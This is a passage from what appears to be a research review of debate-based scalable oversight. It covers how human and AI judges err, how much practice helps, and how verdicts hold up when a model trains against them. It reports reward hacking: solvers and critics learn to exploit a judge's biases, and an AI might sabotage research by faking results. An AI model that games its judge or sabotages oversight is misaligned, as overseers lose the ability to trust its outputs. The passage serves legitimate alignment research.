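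Recognizing an AI's style is also much easier than judging its arguments. A model writing an article usually has no incentive to hide that it is an AI, and a reader who recognizes the article as AI-written still doesn't know whether it is true.

### Biases of court judges

Court judges do work more like a debate judge's. They hear two sides argue, and many do so for decades. But Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly.

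*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) lists experiments that found many familiar biases in professional judges or jurors. Some favored evidence that supported what they already believed, some let irrelevant numbers influence them, and some thought an outcome had been predictable once they knew it. In most of these experiments, participants read a short description of a case, and the researchers changed a detail that should not have mattered.

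Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for five biases in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). All five affected the judges' decisions, but the judges seemed somewhat less susceptible to two of them than other groups, including lay people, had been. Experience may therefore reduce some biases but not others. In debate experiments, this could make one method look better with practiced judges and another with naive ones.

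Court judges also tend to simplify. In a bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared real bail decisions with a statistical model's risk estimates. Judges released defendants with a 75% estimated risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge.

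Court judges get one-sided feedback on their bail decisions. They may learn that someone they released failed to appear, but they can't learn whether someone they jailed would have appeared. AI overseers could have the same problem, because a developer that rejects an AI's proposal will often never learn whether it would have worked. Overseers could learn from such feedback to be too cautious without getting any better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

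Giving people feedback during an experiment can make them look better than they would be in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss experiments in which lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the best-known one, participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and they did relatively well. People in studies without immediate feedback were considerably less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design probably produced the first result, because courts don't provide such feedback. The same criticism applies to any oversight experiment that gives judges feedback that future overseers won't have.

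Replacing a person with a model of that person can reduce some mistakes. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar result with 29 clinicians and attribute it to consistency, because a model always gives the same answer to the same case. An AI judge trained on human verdicts could likewise average out the random errors of the people it learned from, but it would keep the errors they shared.

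### When can beginners stand in for professionals?

Professionals may be more accurate than beginners but respond the same way to a change in method. Suppose beginners are right 60% of the time with consultancy and 70% with debate, while professionals are right 75% and 85% of the time. A study of beginners would underestimate professionals' accuracy by 15 points but correctly estimate the 10-point benefit of debate. If debate instead added 20 points for professionals, experience and method would interact, and a study of beginners would also underestimate the benefit for professionals.

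Mock-jury research has good data on how students' average judgments compare with those of other adults. Brian Bornstein and colleagues, in *Mock Juror Sampling Issues in Jury Simulation Research* (2017), combined 53 studies with 17,716 participants. The two groups didn't differ in how often they returned guilty verdicts or in the damages they awarded, and the differences on other measures were small or inconsistent. This supports using students in such studies, but it is weak evidence about the effect of practice because real jurors are mostly beginners too. Equal rates of guilty verdicts also don't show that the groups were equally accurate, since they could have convicted different people.

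Economists have compared students with people who make similar decisions for a living. Guillaume Fréchette reviewed 13 such studies in *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals Versus Students* (2015) and found that both groups usually led to the same broad conclusions about economic theory. One exception is Michael Haigh and John List's *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), which studied people's tendency to take fewer risks when they see results more often. Haigh and List expected experience to weaken this tendency, but it was stronger in traders from the Chicago Board of Trade than in students, so a study of students alone would have detected it but underestimated its strength in traders.

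*Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?* (Iflaah Salman, Ayse Tosun Misirli and Natalia Juristo, 2015) compared the quality of code that students and professionals wrote. There were some differences when the professionals used their usual approach, but the two groups performed similarly when the approach was new to both. This supports using naive judges as stand-ins for overseers who are new to a method, but it is weaker evidence about overseers who will use the method every day for years.

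Experience can even reverse a result. Erik Arisholm and Dag Sjøberg (2004) asked 99 professional consultants and 59 students to make changes to a Java program that came in two versions. One had a central part that controlled the rest, and the other spread control across many parts, as experts generally recommend. Senior consultants worked faster with the distributed version, but students and junior consultants did far better with the centralized one. A researcher who tested only students would have recommended the wrong design for senior consultants, and vice versa.

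A similar reversal could happen in oversight. A detailed debate with many cross-references might help judges who know how to follow it and overwhelm those who don't, while a short summary might help the inexperienced judges and hinder the experienced ones. Beginners' results often show the correct direction of an effect, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Studies of algorithmic advice in criminal justice suggest that results from lay people may not hold for professionals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which an algorithm's advice made lay people's predictions more accurate. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, court judges followed the algorithm's recommendations about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not change significantly. Experience may not explain the difference, because court judges also have information that the algorithm lacks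 and goals other than prediction. Still, a developer that relied on the laboratory study would have expected an improvement that the field trial did not find.

In accounting, Robert Libby, Robert Bloomfield and Mark Nelson advise researchers in *Experimental Research in Financial Accounting* (2002) to match participants to the goal of the study and not to use more sophisticated people than it requires. Students are suitable for studying general features of human reasoning or how people respond to a market's rules. If the theory depends on knowledge people acquire at work, participants need that knowledge. Professionals' time is scarce, so using them where students would do leaves fewer for studies that need them.

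### Where the comparison with AI oversight breaks down

Most of this research relied on outcomes that someone could check. Lie-detection researchers knew who had lied, and programmers could run their code. Researchers could therefore tell whether experience had helped, and correct the training if it hadn't. Developers could do neither on questions that only a superhuman system can answer, so they might spend years training overseers in a skill that had stopped working, as Expert 3's skill did when o1-Pro appeared.

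The opponents also were either people with ordinary abilities or AI models now far behind the best. In most lie-detection studies, the liars were students with little or nothing to gain, and they hadn't practiced on thousands of judges to learn which lies worked. A lawyer may be more persuasive than a court judge, but both can usually understand the same arguments.

Evidence that practice fails should carry over to superhuman opponents more readily than evidence that it works. Training that works against ordinary opponents may still fail against a superhuman one. But if years of experience don't help police officers catch ordinary liars, there is little reason to expect similar experience to help against a much better liar.

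Debate may be an exception, because most fields with good measures of accuracy lack a second expert. A police officer in a lie-detection study, for example, watches a single speaker, as a judge does in consultancy. Court judges hear from two sides, but there is often no independent record of the truth against which to score them. Debate experiments are therefore still needed to measure the value of practice in debate.

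## What happens to a trained judge when the AI grows stronger or is trained on the judge's verdicts?

The most direct test of practice would be to train a judge on weak debaters and then have it judge much stronger ones. With people this would take months, and a trained person can't become a beginner again for comparison. With AI judges, researchers can train one copy of a model, leave another unchanged, and show both the same debates. The experiments so far come close to this test but don't run it exactly. They also show that a judge's verdicts can get worse even if the judge stays the same, because the system it judges learns from those verdicts.

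### Training AI judges on debates

The AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* had no training in judging, so they resemble naive human judges. Across nine tasks with 128 questions each, stronger debaters made these judges somewhat more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. The researchers suspected that the judges' inexperience was part of the reason, since developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. They suggested training the judges further on this task, which is called fine-tuning, and comparing them with people.

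In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) fine-tuned two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to judge debates between two copies of GPT-4o. They took exam-style questions with ten options and kept the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. The debaters argued over each question for three turns. The judges trained on 500 debates labeled with the right answers. For comparison, the researchers trained "blind" judges on the same 500 questions without the debates.

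On 1,000 new questions, the blind GPT-3.5 judge was right 69.2% of the time, and the GPT-3.5 judge that read debates was right 73.2% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 73.0% and 79.3%. Both debate judges did slightly better when the debaters used the best of four drafts for each speech. A GPT-3.5 judge without fine-tuning never did better than the blind judge, whichever model was debating. George and colleagues conclude from this that the judge must be fine-tuned. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the blind judge had practiced on similar questions (500 of them).

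Training on debaters of mixed skill, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, did not work. George and colleagues presume that the judge eventually learned to ignore the debates. If this guess is right, practice could make judges worse, because someone who hears many poor debates may sensibly conclude that debates contain little information, and then pay too little attention to good debaters later.

George and colleagues also had a judge trained on their strongest debaters judge weaker ones, and its accuracy fell along with the debaters' skill. The test that matters for oversight is the reverse, where a judge trained on weaker debaters judges stronger ones. A reader of the post objected that the weaker debates may have looked less like the ones the judge was trained on. An untrained judge ranked the debaters in roughly the same order, so they did differ in skill, but the trained judge's accuracy could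 still have fallen because the debates were unfamiliar.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* comes closer to testing a trained judge against an AI that grows stronger. Its judge, the copy of GPT-4 that learned from human verdicts, stayed fixed while a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, learned to win debates in front of it. The judge had never trained on these debaters. During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When the researchers trained consultants instead, the judge accepted their answers more often, but its accuracy did not improve.

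To check whether the debaters had learned to argue well or only to please this one judge, the team compared win rates under the trained judge with win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, so much of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they had trained against. The debaters also came to quote 96% more of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less. These results are good evidence that training against a fixed judge is safer when the AI faces an opponent. They are weaker evidence that a trained judge can cope with stronger debaters, because even the improved 8B model is probably a worse debater than the people and GPT-4 models whose debates the judge trained on.

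### A judge that keeps learning

The LessWrong forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares fixed judges with judges that kept learning, although only on a toy task. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of a picture's 36 squares. An AI agent sees the whole picture, says what the picture shows and chooses squares to support its answer. In debate, an opponent chooses some of the squares.

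The fixed judge had learned from squares picked at random. As the consultant searched harder for squares that would persuade the judge, accuracy fell on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. Accuracy stayed about level in debate. But even with the strongest debaters, it was never more than 2.9 points higher than with a consultant who picked squares at random, so the opponent mostly kept accuracy from falling and added little information.

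The other judges kept training on the evidence that the current agents chose, and were told the right answer each time. On handwritten digits, one of these judges was right 95.8% of the time with a consultant and at most 92.3% with debaters. The fixed judge had been right 60.6% of the time with random squares. Debate no longer had a clear advantage once the judge had learned how the agents chose their evidence.

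Continued practice let a weak judge keep up with a very strong opponent, but only because the judge was told the right answer every time, which would not be possible for overseers of a superhuman system. The result also suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy could shrink with practice, in which case studies of beginners would overstate it. The human evidence doesn't show this so far, since practiced judges in both large reading-comprehension studies still did ten points better with debate than with consultancy.

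A trained judge may also learn to defer to the AI. When the judge in the toy experiment could see the agent's answer, its best strategy was mostly to believe it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, shows why that habit is risky. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge without special training decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, judges checked much less after a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony to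 summarize.

Practice might teach judges to check a critic's claims. However, the critics in the two failed pairings were no better than their judges at spotting wrong solutions, so more checking might not have helped. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update that added mathematics, found that debate helped all but the weakest pairings. One family of models gained on mathematics but not on code, so success depended on the task as well as the models.

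### Can AI judges stand in for people?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave debates on the same topics to people and to AI models. The people improved, but of five commercial models judging without special instructions, only GPT-5.2 clearly did, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

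The judges' starting points may explain part of the difference. Most of the commercial models already knew the facts and had little room to improve, whereas more than half of the people began with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then did slightly worse after reading debates that should have corrected it, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%. But they had instructed it both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. It may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debates.

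Human and AI judges can also differ when neither knows the answer in advance. Khan and colleagues hid the story from both, and people were more accurate with every method tested. An AI judge's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of a person's, and debate can even help one and hurt the other.

AI judges are better suited to showing how a method can fail. If training on weak debates can teach a model to ignore debates, researchers should check whether it has the same effect on people. AI judges also allow much larger experiments than human studies do. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people. But AI judges reveal much less about how fast people learn or which wrong arguments people find tempting. George and colleagues' judges needed 500 labeled debates to gain about six points, and nobody knows how many sessions a person would need for the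 same gain.

If the future overseer is an AI model, these experiments are direct evidence about it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that developers could plausibly use each generation of models to judge the next. They also warn that a judge and a debater with similar designs and training data may fail differently from a person facing a superhuman system.

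### Why reward favors a judge's errors

Most experiments so far test whether a judge is right about a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the verdicts. A developer who uses the verdicts as reward makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answers the judge accepted, including wrong ones. When a system learns to exploit a judge's errors in this way, researchers call it judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive, since the reward alone is enough to select for answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

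A simple formula shows how the problem can feed itself. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are right, a the judge's chance of accepting a right answer and b its chance of accepting a wrong one. The average reward is

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A system trained on the judge's verdicts can raise its reward by being right more often (raising p) or by making its wrong answers more convincing (raising b, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts). Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises its expected reward by a − b, where a is the share of right answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, that gain is 0.7. If training raises b to 60%, the gain falls to 0.3. On harder questions, more of the system's answers are wrong, so it gains more from making wrong answers convincing.

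A judge's average accuracy before the AI is trained on the judge's verdicts is a poor guide to its accuracy afterward, because the earlier figure was measured on the answers the AI used to give. A judge that is right about 95% of those answers may be wrong about nearly all the answers that training eventually favors, if they come from the other 5%.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the reward. They kept the judge fixed and held back the correct answers to measure accuracy. Reward kept rising, but after a while the model's answers became less accurate and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial.

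In a second version, a critic argued against each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the real answers supplied the reward. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training. Developers often have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, point out that a coding agent should write maintainable code, and passing a test doesn't show that it has.

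The critic could also hack the judge. In early trials with no limit on the length of its criticism, it won on almost every question by exploiting a bias of the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. They limited criticisms to 150 words, which worked but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

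When they weakened the judge, the solver exploited it sooner, so a better judge does delay exploitation. Letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the weakness. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge's verdicts deteriorate may matter more than how good they are at the start. If so, comparing practiced and naive judges before training begins could miss the more important difference.

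They also found that learning to win over the judge transferred to new questions more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model that learns to exploit one weakness can earn reward on almost every question.

Finally, they used the real answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or criticism may have changed them too rarely. Even if practice did nothing to stop false arguments, it could help by making the judge respond more reliably to good criticism, which would give an honest critic something to learn from.

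### What practice can and cannot prevent

Suppose that each wrong argument has a probability q of convincing the judge, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n arguments succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a wrong argument fools the judge, is 5%, at least one of 50 wrong arguments succeeds 92% of the time. If practice reduces q to 1%, the figure falls to 40%, but it returns to 92% with about 255 arguments. Making a judge five times harder to fool therefore means that it takes about five times as many attempts to reach the same chance of success. Training involves many attempts. Even the fairly small training run by Arnesen's team added 7,512 pairs of speeches in each of two rounds.

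Real arguments aren't independent. If all 50 were versions of the same argument, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success could be close to 5%. But an argument that worked once would then keep working, which makes the error useful to a system in training. The calculation also assumes that the judge never learns from being fooled. A human judge could learn if given feedback, which is a real advantage over a frozen model, but without feedback a practiced judge is effectively frozen too.

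Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. The first error reinforces flawed reasoning, while the second only withholds a reward. In their successful pairings, the critic lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right solutions they rejected about the same. If practice made judges more accurate only because they accepted more right answers, it would do little against judge hacking.

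### Do practiced judges make the same mistakes?

A developer could use several judges, so that an argument would have to convince most of them. This helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's average error as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where K is the number of judges, ε is each one's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If errors are unrelated, seven judges reduce the variance to a seventh. If the correlation is 0.5, they reduce it only to four sevenths, which is less than two independent judges would achieve. The best AI judges in that study shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

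Practiced human judges could have the same problem. The New York judges had settled on common norms, and Khan and colleagues had dropped the people who agreed least with the others, so the judges within each group may have had the same blind spots. Beginners have no shared training, so they are more likely to be confused in different ways.

But errors that are more alike are not necessarily worse. Imagine that a common weakness makes every judge err on some questions, and that each judge errs independently on the rest. In the invented figures below, beginners err on 20% of the remaining questions and practiced judges on 5%.

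| Percentage of verdicts that are wrong | One judge | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, common weakness on 5% of questions | 24.0 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Practiced judges, the same common weakness | 9.8 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Practiced judges, common weakness on 8% of questions | 12.6 | 8.7 | 8.0 |

In the second row, practice makes judges' errors more alike because it removes the independent ones. About half of a practiced judge's mistakes are common to all the judges, compared with a fifth of a beginner's. Practiced judges are still at least as good at every panel size. Beginners do better only if shared training adds new common weaknesses, as in the third row, and even then only in panels of nine or more. In every case, a system rewarded by a panel's majority verdict would be drawn towards the common weakness.

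Beginners also share weaknesses. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that decades of psychology research have found systematic distortions in how people evaluate options. Liu and colleagues sorted judges by the reasoning the judges gave for their verdicts, and found no type of reasoning that protected them from the biases the study tested.

The voting results from Carro and colleagues also hint at shared errors. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, so majority votes in groups of three should have been right about 67% of the time if their errors were independent. They were right 62.5% of the time, but there were so few groups that chance could explain the gap.

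None of the debate studies has measured whether practiced people make more similar errors than beginners do. The closest human evidence comes from the five experts at recognizing AI-written articles, who had learned separately and whose majority vote stayed accurate when one of them failed on a new model. Among AI judges, Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from a pool of five different models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of the same model. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the identical panels, and wrong answers more often than right ones in the mixed panels.

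These results suggest that how judges practice may matter as much as whether they practice. The New York team's feedback sessions spread useful techniques through the whole group, but would have spread a mistaken one just as efficiently. Judges who train in separate groups, with different debaters and teachers, could benefit from practice without all acquiring the same blind spots.

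## Which claims about oversight does each kind of judge support?

Researchers draw different conclusions from experiments with judges, and a group that suits one conclusion may be useless for another. The choice of judges should therefore depend on the goal of the study. For example, a few well-trained people can show that a method is learnable, but their results provide little evidence of how thousands of contractors would use it.

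| Claim | Judges needed | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people, with training, can use the method to find the truth | A few practiced judges | People can learn to use the method | How many could learn it, and at what cost |
| 2. Method A beats method B | Either kind if practice helps both methods equally, otherwise both kinds | Which method to choose for those judges | Whether the ranking holds for other judges or a stronger AI |
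| 3. The method works for ordinary raters | People from the real workforce, with the training they will really get | What a developer can expect from that workforce now | What happens over months of work in which bad answers are rare |
| 4. The verdicts are good enough to train a model | The judges who will supply the reward, tested while the model trains | Training on these verdicts improves the model | Longer training, stronger models and questions without known answers |
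| 5. Accuracy rises as debaters become more skilled | Judges whose amount of practice stays the same at every level of debater skill | The trend over the range tested | Whether the trend continues |
| 6. Judges' errors stay below a stated limit, even on arguments selected to exploit them | The judges who will do the job, facing opponents who search for their weaknesses | The limit held against those opponents | Weaknesses that no tester found |

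### Some people can learn the method

A few successes, even by untrained beginners, are enough to show that some people, with training, can use a method to find the truth. Failures by beginners are only weak evidence against this claim, since the beginners may only have needed practice. Practiced judges were right in 84% of debates in the New York experiment and 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues, which supports the claim well for questions about hidden stories.

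To show that particular people are unusually good judges, a researcher has to pick them before the test. Nobody had named New York's two perfect judges in advance, and a pair who are wrong 8% of the time would judge the same 36 debates without a mistake about one time in 20. A developer would also need to know whether one person in two could learn the method or only one in a hundred.

### One method beats another

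Many published debate experiments compare two methods, and the choice of judge can matter in these comparisons in a way that is easy to miss. The figures below are invented.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced judges | 84% | 78% | +6 points |
| Naive judges | 62% | 64% | −2 points |

Debate could work better than consultancy for practiced judges but worse for naive ones. When two experts contradict each other, naive judges may lose track of who has answered whom and so guess more often, while practiced judges may use the contradictions to find the weak point. A researcher who tested only one kind of judge would then recommend the worse method for the other kind.

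Mixing the groups doesn't solve the problem. If half the judges in the experiment were practiced, debate would come out two points ahead, a figure that describes neither group. For a workforce in which a share s of the judges are practiced, the advantage of debate is

6s − 2(1 − s) = 8s − 2

percentage points. It is zero when s is 25%, so the developer should choose debate if more than a quarter of its judges are practiced and consultancy if fewer are.

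Testing one group would have been enough only if debate had the same advantage in both, with no interaction between practice and method. If the interaction had been milder, with debate helping both groups by different amounts, testing either group would have shown the right ranking of methods but not how much debate helps the other group.

Whether an interaction exists can also depend on how the researcher measures the benefit. Increases in accuracy from 62% to 68% and from 90% to 96% are both gains of six points, but the first removes about a sixth of the wrong verdicts and the second removes more than half. A developer that cares about the proportion of mistakes removed would conclude that the method helped the more accurate group much more.

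Nobody has found a reversal among human judges like the one in the invented example. The closest evidence that one could happen is the toy experiment with image classifiers, where debate lost its clear advantage when the judges kept learning.

The comparison between debate and consultancy also depends on how the consultant's answer is chosen. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call consultancy a weak baseline when the experimenter assigns the consultant a wrong answer half the time. If debate beats that baseline, it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a stronger baseline, in which the AI defends an answer it chose itself. The choice of baseline matters for a second reason when the judges are practiced humans, because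 weeks with consultants that are wrong half the time would make them too suspicious of one that is usually right.

That study also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to its AI judges, because a single criticism of the proposed answer gave them most of the benefit. The comparison would be worth repeating with both kinds of human judge, since people who have learned to look for unanswered points could gain more from rebuttals than beginners, who may gain as little as the AI judges did.

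### Ordinary raters can use the method

A developer should test a method meant for ordinary raters on people from its own workforce, some new and some with months of experience, under the pay and time limits they will really have. Beginners alone don't fully represent these raters, because people who do the job for a living are beginners only at the start. Jain and colleagues' raters became noticeably more accurate between one wave of the study and the next.

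Participants in online studies are also a selected group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accepted only native English speakers with an approval rate of 95% on Prolific. Liu and colleagues required a rate of 100%, then excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words per minute. This screening is sensible for measuring how arguments affect attentive readers, but a developer that doesn't screen its raters this way would also collect verdicts from people like the 31 who were excluded.

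It also matters whether the developer will use single verdicts or combine them. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups of three judges were right 65.3% of the time after a debate when their answers were weighted by confidence, compared with 62.5% by simple majority.

A single session can't show how people perform when bad answers are rare. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how people who audit an AI's work will find it hard to stay attentive because nearly everything they see will be fine. If one output in 500 is harmful and an auditor reads 50 a day, a harmful one turns up about every ten working days. In most debate experiments, one of the two answers is always false, so even the practiced judges have had no practice at staying attentive when bad answers are rare.

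### The verdicts are good enough to train a model

Accuracy can mislead when a developer plans to use a judge's verdicts as a reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a judge who believes whatever the AI argues for. When they let a model choose its own side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have been more than 90% accurate. But the model would have received the same reward for arguing for a wrong answer. The next table compares such a judge with one who checks answers and makes mistakes, when both see answers from a model that is right 95% of the time. The numbers are invented.

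| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Extra chance of reward for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0 points |
| Checks, with mistakes | 90% | 30% | 89% | 60 points |

The less accurate judge is the only one worth training on. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this directly, with what they call the agent score difference:

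ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to a true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to a false answer after an AI has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The credulous judge scores zero. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the measure amounts to the judge's ordinary score, so accuracy is misleading mainly in consultancy and similar methods.

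If practice teaches judges to defer to a model that is usually right, it could raise their accuracy but lower this score. A beginner might be a better source of reward if they stubbornly check everything, but not if they guess.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test of their measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate did best, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. They suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. People in New York found that conversation gave them ways to catch a dishonest consultant, so practice might change this result.

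In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge verified what the critic said. A developer could check for both conditions before relying on any judges. If the judges are human, a researcher could track how often they look up a quotation or work through an example, and whether practice makes them do so more or less.

Passing that check would still not show that the verdicts remain good once the model starts adapting to them. Testing that requires training a model and measuring its accuracy along the way. Kenton and colleagues did this with an AI judge, averaging eight separate verdicts on every answer. In some runs they first instructed the model to misbehave, and training still made it more accurate. Collecting eight human verdicts on every answer would be extremely expensive, so people's judgments will probably reach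 a model mostly through an AI judge that imitates them. In that case, an experiment with people tests only the judgments that the AI judge is meant to copy.

### Better debaters make judges more accurate

To test whether accuracy rises with the debaters' skill, a researcher has to keep the judges' skill the same. Naive judges make this easy, because each person can see one debate at one level of debater skill. Practiced judges can improve during the study. If they improve by four points between March and June, and the stronger debaters arrive in June, the researcher will wrongly attribute that gain to the debaters. Khan and colleagues' late test of weaker debaters was partly protected from this error, because any benefit from practice would have reduced the fall in accuracy they found.

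A trend found with one kind of judge may not hold for the other. For example, a more skilled debater can answer an opponent more precisely, but this helps only judges who notice the added precision. To show that a trend with debater skill is general, researchers therefore need to test each kind of judge with debaters of at least two skill levels.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters gave truth a larger advantage, but they used only five AI debaters and one AI judge, and they say the trend is not guaranteed to hold for superhuman systems. There is also some evidence that it may not always hold for current ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when the judge and the debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues think their AI results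 fit this pattern. Their human judges did gain, although the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest of all, and the researchers call their interpretation tentative because they never varied the gap directly. If stronger debaters stop helping beyond some point, practice might well move that point, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

### Errors stay low under deliberate attack

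The hardest claim to support is that judges' errors stay below some limit, because the limit has to hold for the arguments most likely to fool them. Liu and colleagues took a first step towards testing such arguments, using debates about four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding length, jargon or faulty logic. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away. This selection was fairly mild and was made without trying the debates on people first, but it was enough to produce the 8.6-point shift in human verdicts.

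Only 30% of the people who saw a rewritten debate could say which side had used the tricks. These people chose that side less often than the rest did (48% compared with 63%). This gives some hope that training people to look for tricks would help. But those who noticed the tricks may have been more careful readers to begin with, and learning to notice these four tricks would not prepare people for different ones.

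People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. If speaking order has such a large effect, an error limit could fail without any clever argument. But each story kept the same order in all its versions, so differences between the four stories could explain part of the gap.

### What a safety case assumes about the judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside the company that built it. The AI works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

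Their argument has four steps:

1. Training brings the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. With such play, the system gives wrong answers at no more than a small rate.
3. Continued training during use keeps that rate from growing.
4. A system with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

Human judges matter most in the second step. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by an appeal to emotion. They assume that people's systematic error is limited, and that the AI model standing in for those people adds only limited systematic error of its own.

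On this view, naive judges who are right 62% of the time because they often guess could still train a model, though it would be slow and very expensive. But practiced judges who are right 90% of the time and all fall for the same kind of argument would teach the model to use that kind of argument.

Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates as evidence about the human judges, but they list problems with that evidence. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with the truth, but the result may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how low the error has to be, either. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most difficult parts of the whole argument. They hope to improve it with better tools, the right number and type of judges, and rules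 that let debaters block questions people tend to get wrong. They do not say whether the right type of judge has months of practice.

An invented example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs 30 harmful ones to sabotage the research. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the AI will almost never reach 30. At 3%, it will reach 30 about half the time. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if the system had chosen it to do the most damage, so a small mistake in estimating judges' errors could overturn the conclusion.

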